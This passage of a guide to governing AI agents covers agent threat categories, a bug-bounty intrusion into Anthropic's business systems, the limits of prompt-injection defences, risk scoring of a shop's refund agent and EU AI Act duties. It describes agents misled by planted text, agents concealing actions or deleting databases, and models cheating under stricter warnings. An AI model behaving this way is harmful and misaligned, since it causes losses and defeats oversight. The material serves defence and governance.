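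| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | A compromised tool, plug-in or agent alters behaviour or exposes data | Who maintains each connector, and who approves updates? |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Where does the code run, and what can it reach? |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False stored information influences later work | Who can add to the memory, and can staff inspect and erase it? |
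| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages misdirect other agents | How does each agent check where a message came from? |
| 8. Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps | At what point would the chain stop? |
| 9. Exploitation of human trust | A polished explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action | Does the approver see the records or only the agent's summary? |
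| 10. Rogue agents | The agent conceals what it does or acts on its own | Who would notice, and who can switch it off? |

The categories overlap. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite Amazon Q, a coding assistant, as their example of tool misuse, but it would fit equally well under supply chain vulnerabilities because an outsider had slipped destructive instructions into a published version of the product. Their example of a rogue agent is the Replit deletion, which involved no attacker. A deployer should therefore work through all ten questions for each agent rather than try to assign each danger to a single row.

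### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

A dispute from October 2026 shows how much an attacker can reach through ordinary connected software. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used its own AI agents to get into business systems at Anthropic, under Anthropic's programme for rewarding researchers who find vulnerabilities. The agents exploited weaknesses in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They were Cathedral's tools rather than its target, and they did not need prompt injection.

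Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages. In its draft report, it described the result as a wake-up call for every American company, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). Cathedral also said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

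Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. The company said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of failing to disclose everything it had done, as the programme's rules required.

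Cathedral's 12-hour figure appears to cover only its attack through third-party tools, the easier route. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic also disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the weaknesses.

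Both companies have an interest in how people see the incident. Cathedral sells security tools, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, while Anthropic has a reputation for safety to protect. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, gave the most useful judgement when he reviewed the report for *The Washington Post*. He considered the findings significant, and said that connected third-party applications are a problem for companies generally but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. An organisation that connects an agent to a dozen such applications gives attackers the same routes in, and may also let them reach the agent's memory and credentials.

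### Will better models solve prompt injection?

Security specialists disagree about whether developers can train the weakness to prompt injection out of models. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on mbgsec, a security blog that favours hard limits, complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still believed prompt injection could be fixed. Meta called it a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all large language models.

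The optimists have some evidence, since the weakest model in the Gray Swan competition failed 17 times as often as the strongest, which shows that a developer's choices matter. Agents may also not need to be perfect, because organisations employ people who sometimes fall for fraudulent emails.

The main evidence that defences are weaker than reported is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. In their original tests, most of the defences reportedly stopped nearly all attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Developers have since replaced the models used, so the percentages are out of date, but testing a defence against a fixed set of known attacks still doesn't show that it will stop someone who studies it and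 adapts. Better models also help attackers, who can use their own agents to make thousands of attempts cheaply.

Limits on access can protect an organisation even when it cannot predict what an attacker will write. If the payment system can refund only the original card, planted text cannot make the agent send the money to a stranger, however persuasive it is. But such limits make agents less useful, and Meta concedes that some valuable uses, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive, do not fit the rule of two well. Approval can also fail when people click through warnings without reading them. Meta is researching whether oversight agents could do some of the approving, but an attacker might deceive those agents too.

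For now, the evidence favours assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what an agent can do, especially where it can move money, reveal personal data or delete records. If the shop caps each refund at €200 and pays only the original card, one successful injection can cost it no more than €200 in refunds. It would still need a daily cap on total refunds to limit its losses if an attacker succeeds a thousand times. A better model is still worth paying for, because it should reduce how often these limits are needed.

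## Listing the agents and scoring their risk

A cap on refunds protects the shop only if someone there knows that the refund agent exists and what it can pay. An organisation therefore needs a list of its agents before it can decide how to limit them. The work runs in this order:

1. Find every agent, including those that staff adopted themselves and those that arrived in a software update.
2. Name a person who answers for each agent.
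3. Record its purpose, tools, credentials, data and autonomy level, the people it affects and the places where it operates.
4. Ask the supplier about anything the organisation cannot see for itself.
5. Score each kind of action, then approve the agent, change it or refuse it.
6. Set a review date, and write down which changes would bring the review forward.

### Three frameworks to borrow from

Three published frameworks cover most of this work. The oldest is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out the context and the possible harms), measure (test and track) and manage (decide and respond). The framework is intended for voluntary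 use, according to NIST's project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

NIST wrote the framework before companies used agents widely. When the agency asked for comments on agent security, a supplement for agents was among the most repeated requests, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Researchers at UC Berkeley had published their own 67-page extension of the framework in February, which PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* describes. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. Its emblem shows the same four functions, so records organisations file under them now will probably still fit.

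ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to run its AI. NIST mapped its own framework onto the standard's final draft, which has separate clauses for assessing risks, treating them and assessing a system's impact. Adoption is voluntary too, but this is the only one of the three that an outside auditor can certify an organisation against. RockCyber's *AI Governance Playbook*, a consultancy's guide, suggests doing the practical work under NIST's framework and adding ISO/IEC 42001 later if the organisation needs a certificate. The certificate concerns how an organisation manages AI, so a certified supplier can still sell an unreliable agent. A buyer should check which products the certificate covers and ask for test results.

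Singapore's framework is the most useful for scoring because the government wrote it specifically for agents. The digital ministry announced it on 22 January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The country's infocomm and media authority published the current version, 1.5, in May after comments from more than 60 companies (IMDA, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). This version adds lists of the factors that make an agent's mistakes more likely or more harmful, and case studies from companies that use agents. Those companies describe their own work and give little data on how often their agents failed. Compliance is voluntary (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The framework has no legal force in Europe or North America, but anyone there can use its lists.

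### Finding the agents

IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. Agents can enter an organisation by several routes. An engineer at the software company might install a second coding agent on a laptop and pay for it with a personal card. A routine update to the employer's recruitment software might add a feature that replies to applicants. A firm on ChatGPT Enterprise has Dots switched on by default.

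No single record lists all of these agents. The IT department can list the accounts and access keys that software uses, and the outside applications that staff have given access to their work email and files. Finance can search expense claims for AI subscriptions. The administrator of each existing product can check its settings and release notes for new agent features. The agent on the engineer's laptop may not appear in any of these places, so the organisation also has to ask its staff. They will answer more honestly if they won't be punished for admitting to an unapproved agent.

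The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, also limits what an overlooked agent can reach. By default, it confines the agent features in a supplier's software to that supplier's own products. A new agent in the recruitment software could still misuse applicants' data there, but it could not get into another supplier's payroll software. IMDA recommends issuing every agent's identity and permissions from one central system. This helps keep the list current, because a new agent cannot log in to the company's systems until someone has registered it.

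It makes sense to write one entry per deployment rather than one per product, because the same assistant poses a minor risk when it summarises meetings and a serious one when it can pay invoices. Fifty engineers who use a coding agent with the same tools and permissions need only one entry.

### The owner and the entry

The owner should be a named person with the authority to switch the agent off. IMDA would accept a department, but a person is easier to reach when an agent starts paying false claims at night. The owner can share the work with others. At PwC Singapore, the owner of a report-drafting agent confirms that the business needs it and remains accountable for its use. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the agent, and specialists review what it drafts. If nobody is willing to own an agent, the organisation should turn it off.

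A completed entry for the shop's refund agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service; the deputy covers absences |
| Purpose | Answer refund requests and pay those that meet the shop's policy. Not for warranty or injury claims |
| Supplier | Customer-service software firm (provider), which rents its model from another company |
| Tools | Order database, payment system, customer email, customer notes |
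| Credentials | Own account. Read-only key for orders; write access to notes; refund-only key for payments, renewed every 90 days |
| Data | Names, addresses, order histories, photographs, payment references |
| Text from outsiders | Customers' messages and photographs |
| Autonomy | Refunds: level 4, with a clerk approving any above €200. Refusals, emails and notes: level 5, no approval |
| People affected | Customers, including those whose claims it refuses |
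| Places of use | European Union, United States, Canada |
| Worst plausible action | Pays false claims in bulk before anyone notices |
| How to stop it | Owner or duty manager disables the payment key |
| Open question | Supplier has not shared tests of the agent with payment tools connected |
| Decision | Approved on 1 December 2026, with a daily cap of €20,000 on all refunds |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, tools, access or refund policy change |

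The autonomy row shows that the shop had thought carefully about large payments but had let the agent refuse customers without review. At PocketOS, the credentials row would have been the most useful. A search for all the keys the coding agent could read, not just those someone had meant to give it, might have found the token it used to delete the database.

### What to ask suppliers

The shop can fill in most of the entry itself. For the rest it depends on its supplier, and it has more bargaining power before it signs the contract than afterwards. It should ask:

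- Which model does the agent run on, and how much notice will you give before changing it?
- How have you tested the agent with its tools connected, and can we see the failures as well as the successes?
- Has anyone outside your company tested it, and what exactly did they test?
- Can we give each agent its own identity and narrow, expiring keys?
- Does the log record every tool call, and can we export it?
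- Can we stop one agent without stopping all of them?
- Who receives our data, and does anyone train models on it?
- What security incidents have you had, and how soon would you tell us about the next one?

Often the supplier does not know, because it rents its model and cannot foresee how each customer will set up the agent. Other suppliers know but don't publish what they know. HubSpot hired specialists to try to break into its Breeze agents (a penetration test), but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. They also found that business platforms tend to define safety as regulatory compliance and data security, so a customer who asks how an agent behaves may receive a data-protection certificate.

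NIST also notes that a supplier may measure risk differently from its customer. A supplier might count a refund as successful when the payment goes through, while the shop wants to know whether the shopper was entitled to it.

An unanswered question leaves an agent's risk unknown, and IMDA counts poor visibility into a supplier's agent as a reason to rate failure as more likely. The framework suggests finding another supplier, building the agent in-house, or narrowing the agent's job, for instance by keeping it away from sensitive data. If the agent can take actions that nobody can undo, the safest course is to assume the worst plausible answer when scoring it, until the supplier provides a better one.

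### What suppliers had published by the end of 2025

The 2025 AI Agent Index is the best evidence on how much suppliers disclose. Staufer and colleagues chose its 30 agents from 95 candidates, and 13 of the 30 are business platforms. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry. The researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

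| Public information on 31 December 2025 | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, rather than only its model | 4 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Documented isolation from other systems (sandboxing) | 9 |
| Detailed record of the agent's actions | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
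| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Acts autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 4 |

Of the 240 entries about safety, 135 were blank. Business platforms had the highest share missing, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any published safety evaluation of the agent.

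These counts are nearly a year old and predate both Dots and Muse. A blank means that the researchers found nothing public. Some suppliers may have tested thoroughly and share the results with customers under a confidentiality agreement. The Index also left out specialised products such as refund agents, which may be better or worse documented. Buyers probably won't find the missing information on a supplier's website, so the contract should require the supplier to provide it.

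### Scoring each action

Risk is usually defined as a combination of likelihood and impact, and IMDA's framework lists factors for both. An agent can do more harm if it handles sensitive data, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. It is more likely to go wrong if it plans its own work, has a complicated task, reads material from outsiders or interacts with other agents. The framework has no points system, so each organisation has to decide how to weigh these factors.

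One of its case studies shows a simple way to do this. Dayos, a business automation company, replaced its IT help-desk software with an agent. Before launch, it asked three questions about every type of request: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests fell into the lowest-risk tier, where the agent works without an engineer and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. In the middle 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and releases to live systems.

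The questions are good, but at least one of the answers is doubtful. Dayos put password resets in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. If a reset gives an attacker an employee's account, the company can change the password again, but the attacker may already have read the employee's emails. The second question should therefore cover everything that could happen before someone notices the mistake.

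The shop could score its refund agent like this:

| Action | How bad is a mistake? | Can the shop undo it? | Can a person check each one? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay up to €200 | Minor once, severe in bulk | Rarely, once the customer has the money | No, there are too many | Agent pays, within a daily cap; staff check a sample |
| Pay more than €200 | Moderate | Rarely | Yes | Clerk approves |
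| Refuse a claim | Moderate, and the customer bears the cost | Yes, if the customer complains | Only the disputed ones | Agent refuses, and tells the customer how to reach a clerk |
| Change the refund policy | Severe | Only for future claims | Yes | Agent has no access |

The answer to the third question depends on staff time. If the shop receives 10,000 requests a month and a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all would take 500 hours, or the work of about three full-time clerks. A single clerk would end up approving requests without much checking.

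Many organisations rate the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This is quick, but it gives a trivial fault that happens daily (5 × 1) the same score as a ruinous one that almost never happens (1 × 5), even though the trivial fault calls for a repair and the ruinous one for a hard limit or insurance. Averaging the scores of an agent's actions can hide one dangerous payment among a dozen harmless look-ups, so the agent's overall rating should be that of its riskiest action.

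MSD similarly varies the amount of scrutiny. It sorts agents into five levels of agency. The lowest get a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and the highest may also need technical review and testing. Requiring a long form for every meeting summariser would encourage staff to hide their agents.

### Putting the refund agent's risk into money

Some risks can be expressed in money, which lets managers compare them with other costs. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced draft guidance in October. To allow this comparison, the draft encourages organisations to describe technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms.

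Suppose the shop's agent wrongly pays 0.5% of its 10,000 monthly requests, at an average of €40 each. Those 50 wrong payments cost €2,000 a month, or €24,000 a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a mass-refund event, in which an attacker or a faulty instruction leads the agent to pay out €500,000 before anyone stops it. At the €200 limit, this would take 2,500 refunds. Multiplying the probability by the loss gives an expected cost of 0.01 × €500,000 = €5,000 a year.

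The expected cost of €5,000 a year is an average over 100 imagined years, 99 with no loss and one with a loss of €500,000. A large retailer could treat the €5,000 as a running cost, but a small shop might not survive the bad year, so it should also compare the full loss with its cash reserves.

A daily cap on total refunds reduces the second figure. If the cap is *c* and staff take *d* days to stop the agent, the event can cost no more than *c × d*. With a cap of €20,000 and a same-day response, the shop can lose at most €20,000, and the expected cost falls from €5,000 to €200 a year. If the event begins on a Friday evening and nobody responds for three days, the maximum loss rises to €60,000 and the expected cost to €600 a year.

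The cap doesn't prevent routine errors, which cost about €67 a day. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who spread false claims over many days. If ordinary refunds average €13,300 a day, the attacker could take another €6,700 a day without reaching the cap, or €500,000 in about 75 days. The shop therefore still needs to check a sample of ordinary payments.

All of these results depend on guesses:

| | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
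|---|---|---|---|
| Requests wrongly paid | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Cost per year | €4,800 | €24,000 | €96,000 |
| Yearly chance of a mass refund | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Expected cost per year without a cap | €500 | €5,000 | €25,000 |
| Expected cost per year with the cap, stopped the same day | €20 | €200 | €1,000 |

The shop can improve the first guess by checking more claims. If it checked 200 and found one wrong payment, its estimate would be 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.01% to 2.75%, or €50 to €11,000 a month. Ten wrong payments in 2,000 would give the same estimate but narrow the range to roughly €1,000 to €3,700 a month.

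The shop can't learn the yearly chance of a mass refund from experience in any useful time. It would get through a year without one 99% of the time if the chance is 1%, and 90% of the time if it is 10%. This uncertainty is the best argument for the cap. Without a cap, the shop cannot tell whether routine errors or a mass refund is the larger problem, because the high guess for the mass refund exceeds the middle guess for routine errors. With the cap and a same-day response, the mass refund is the smaller problem under every guess in the table, so the shop no longer needs to know its probability.

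The figures also need a baseline. NIST notes that an organisation replacing human work needs to know how well people did it. If the shop's clerks used to pay 0.4% of claims wrongly, the agent adds only €400 a month to the cost of errors, and probably saves far more in wages. The calculation also leaves out customers whose valid claims the agent refuses. Those refusals save the shop money, so they would appear as a benefit if only the shop's losses were counted.

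### Why expected loss fails for harm to people's rights

The same flaw is much more serious for the recruitment agent. Suppose it screens 5,000 applicants a year and wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 100 people. Most will never learn why they were rejected and few will complain, so the employer's expected loss is small. It gets even smaller the better the employer hides its reasons. Expected loss is therefore not a sound basis for deciding whether the agent treats people fairly.

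An average can also hide who bears the harm. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 applicants have gaps in their work history because of illness or disability. The agent might wrongly reject 11% of them (55 people) and 1% of the other 4,500 (45 people). The overall error rate is still 2%, but an applicant in the smaller group is 11 times as likely to be wrongly rejected. The employer also cannot offset unlawful discrimination against one group with savings elsewhere, as it could a financial loss.

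An impact assessment starts from the people affected rather than from the organisation's losses. The law requires one for some agents, as the sections on European, American state and Canadian law explain, but the general method is useful anywhere. For the recruitment agent, the employer would work through these steps before launch:

1. Describe the decision and everyone it affects. As NIST points out, the people harmed are not always the system's users. Here the users are recruiters, and the people at risk are applicants.
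2. List the ways in which each group could come to harm. The agent might treat an illness as a lack of experience, misread foreign qualifications, or favour a CV with hidden instructions.
3. Record how serious each harm is, how many people it could reach and whether anyone can put it right, without converting it to money. An apology does not restore a job that has gone to someone else.
4. Compare error rates between groups, using past applications that experienced recruiters have judged independently.
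5. Consult people outside the project, such as employee representatives and disability organisations, who may recognise problems that the designers missed.
6. Choose safeguards, and compare the result with doing the work another way, including without an agent.
7. Write down what risk remains, what nobody could measure, and who accepted it.

The last step is to document the risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure, as NIST asks. If only 12 past applicants disclosed a disability, the employer cannot calculate a reliable error rate for them. It should record this gap, since a reader could mistake a missing figure for a good result.

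X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. It also trains recruiters to recognise cases its agents handle badly, such as unusual career paths or candidates with little recorded history. These are sensible safeguards against the second step's harms, but the checkpoints may protect nobody if recruiters almost never overrule the agents, and the case study has no figures on how often they do.

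A fair objection is that an organisation assessing its own agent can always word the assessment to justify approval, whereas a financial estimate at least produces a number that someone can challenge. The organisation can reduce this risk by deciding before the tests which result would stop the launch, and by giving the decision to someone whose bonus does not depend on launching.

### When to reassess and when to refuse

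NIST lists four possible responses to a serious risk: reducing it, transferring it (for example, through insurance), avoiding it or accepting it. The shop's cap reduces the mass-refund risk, and the shop accepts the remaining €20,000 exposure. The owner should sign for any risk the organisation accepts, or pass the decision to senior management if the possible loss exceeds the owner's authority.

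Approval applies only to the agent that the organisation assessed. A new tool, a new model or wider access should trigger a fresh assessment. For example, a refund agent that can now change delivery addresses could send goods to a thief. IMDA also lists changes in the business or the law, and signs of worse performance, as triggers. Suppliers may change a model without any action by the customer, so the contract should include the notice period for such changes.

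IMDA would allow a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to an agent's instructions. That may be too lenient. In the tests by Kouremetis, stricter warnings made some models cheat more, and the shop's mistyped returns period would have been a one-word edit. An organisation can keep the paperwork light for such changes, but it should still rerun its tests.

Some agents should not go live. NIST advises organisations to stop development and deployment when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, and to resume only once they can manage the risk. Most cases are less extreme, but an organisation should still refuse an agent if nobody will own it, if staff cannot stop it quickly, or if its worst plausible loss is more than the organisation could bear and no limit would reduce it. It should also refuse an agent when a fixed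 program would do the job as well, such as refunding customers for every parcel the courier marks as lost.

An organisation can refuse some uses of an agent and allow others. If the employer cannot establish whether its recruitment agent disadvantages disabled applicants, it should not let the agent reject anyone, but it could still use the agent to schedule interviews for candidates a recruiter has chosen.

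## What European Union law requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the main European law written specifically for AI. Its duties take effect in stages, and in July 2026 an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the most demanding ones. Most duties fall on providers. A deployer's duties depend on whether its agent is an AI system, whether the Act prohibits the use, whether the use is high-risk, and whether the agent interacts with people or generates content.

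The Act also applies to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output there. An employer in Toronto that uses an agent to screen applicants for a job in Lyon must therefore comply, and so must the employer's supplier, wherever it is based.

### Is the agent an AI system?

The EU's AI Act almost certainly covers AI agents. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect a physical or digital environment. The European Commission relies on this definition, and on the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, to cover agents.

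Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, agree that an agent meets every part of the definition. They add that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the system around it separately. The model's developer is responsible for the model, and the agent's provider is responsible for the system. A fixed script that refunds every parcel marked as lost would normally fall outside the Act because it makes no inferences.

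Article 4 applies to every deployer of an AI system, however harmless the system. It used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Since July, they only have to take measures to support that understanding, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The shop could meet this duty by teaching its clerks which claims the refund agent tends to misjudge and keeping a record of the training.

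### Is the use prohibited?

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For agents, the Commission draws particular attention to the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. For example, a shop's refund agent told to keep payouts low might learn that repeated warnings persuade confused elderly customers to drop valid claims. The bans require significant harm, so a few lost refunds might not be enough, but the shop should still avoid running an agent that comes close to breaching them.

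Article 5 of the AI Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical and safety uses, and the Commission's guidance on prohibited practices extends this ban to recruitment. The recruitment agent therefore cannot use a tool that infers nervousness from an applicant's face or voice. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

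### Is the use high-risk?

An agent can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must assess. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and critical infrastructure.

The recruitment agent is on the high-risk list because the list covers systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The refund agent is not on it, but would be if the shop also used it to assess whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. The coding agent would be high-risk only if it served as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. The July amendment narrowed "safety component" to exclude systems that only provide convenience, automation or better performance.

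Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence decisions. A provider can claim the exemption if its system only does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has finished;
- detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
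- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make it hard for agents to qualify for this exemption. A system that profiles people never qualifies, and ranking applicants is profiling because it uses personal data to judge how someone would perform at work. Adding a person does not change the classification, so the agent would still be high-risk even if a recruiter approved every rejection, because its purpose would be the same.

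Splitting the work between agents would not exempt the employer from the high-risk rules either. The employer's chain of three agents extracts facts from CVs, ranks candidates and sends replies. Under the draft, all three count as one high-risk system because together they influence who gets an interview. This is so even though the first agent might qualify for the exemption by itself, since the Act lists turning unstructured text into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Treating the agents as one system is sensible, because an error in the first step can prevent a candidate from getting the job.

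The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Does the agent interact with people or generate content?

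Article 50 requires providers to design systems that tell people they are dealing with AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026, so for many organisations it is the first part of the Act to visibly affect their agents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the article applies to agents.

An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot predict whether the agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever contact is reasonably likely. At key steps, such as when it requests authorisation or reports a result, the agent should also identify itself to the person who instructs it.

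The shop could comply by putting a label at the top of each email from the refund agent. A sentence in the shop's terms and conditions would not be enough, and neither would calling the agent an "assistant". One prominent notice is usually sufficient, but the Commission lists complaints handling among the riskier settings where people are likely to need reminders. The shop must disclose even if a clerk could step in. Disclosure is unnecessary only if clerks properly review the messages and send them as the customer's main contact.

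The exception for obvious cases applies when only professional developers can use the coding agent, because they know it is not a person. If the same agent replies to customers who report faults, those customers must be told that they are dealing with an AI system.

This reading stretches the wording of the Act. Article 50(1) covers systems *intended* to interact directly with people, but the Commission applies it to agents *capable* of doing so, as Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* points out. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) calls this a "decisively agentic reading". A provider could challenge it in court, but few will have a reason to because a label costs so little.

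Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can identify them as synthetic. For agents, the duty covers content that people will perceive but not the intermediate steps, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). William Fry adds that the duty does not cover source code or messages exchanged only between machines. The coding agent's code therefore needs no mark, but the refund agent's emails probably do.

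The deployer's duties under Article 50 are narrower. It must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, and tell people when it uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. None of the three agents does any of this. The shop should still check that its supplier's notice appears on its own website, since a breach of Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

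The transparency guidelines are not binding either. The European Commission stated in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption in every language. Its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted.

### What the deployer of a high-risk agent must do

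Article 26 contains most of the duties that the employer will have as the deployer of its recruitment agent. It must:

- use the agent according to the provider's instructions;
- give people with the right skills, training and authority the job of overseeing it;
- make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the agent, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights;
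- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace;
- tell applicants that a high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

The duty to follow the instructions matters more for an agent than for a scoring model, because customers can easily extend an agent. An employer that connects its agent to a tool that searches social media can no longer rely on the provider's tests if those covered only an applicant database and a calendar. The oversight duty also requires more than naming someone to oversee the agent. A recruiter who has ten seconds for each rejection, or who cannot reverse one, lacks the means to oversee it.

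Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the supervisory authority. A public hospital would need this assessment to use the recruitment agent, while a private manufacturer usually would not.

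Article 86 covers decisions that deployers base on the output of most Annex III systems. A person can demand an explanation from the deployer if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An employer that rejects a job applicant ranked by an AI agent would have to explain more than the rank, so it needs to know which criteria the agent applied and whether a recruiter reviewed the ranking.

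It is unclear when the Article 86 right to an explanation begins. White & Case read the postponement as covering only Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the right may have applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes recruitment systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The employer should prepare explanations now, because data protection law already requires them for some automated decisions.

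### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, an organisation takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

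The third is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a manager gives a general office assistant 80 CVs and asks it to pick the best ten. If the assistant's provider had clearly excluded recruitment, the employer may have changed the assistant's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer would then need a risk management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment (a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and registration in the EU's database. An organisation that only rents the assistant could not realistically meet these requirements.

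The original provider would normally have to cooperate and hand over information. But Article 25 removes this duty if the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have all the duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify whether a single careless request is enough to give an employer these duties. Until then, an organisation should tell staff which tasks they must not give to a general assistant, and block those tasks where it can.

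The software company is already the provider of its coding agent, but this has few consequences under the AI Act unless the agent is high-risk.

### When the duties apply

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because the European standards that providers were to use and the national authorities meant to supervise them were behind schedule. It did not postpone the rest of the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) stresses that the existing prohibitions and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

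| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency under Article 50; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions; machine-readable marking for generative systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026 |
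| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

An Annex III system that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one substantially modifies them.

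A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment agent now and stay outside the high-risk duties for as long as the agent did not change. Few agents will qualify for long, because suppliers replace models and customers add tools. Whether a new model always counts as a substantial modification is unsettled, but it would be hard to argue that replacing the component that ranks applicants is a minor change. To keep the exemption, the employer might have to refuse upgrades that would make the agent fairer or more secure.

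### Does a general agent have an intended purpose?

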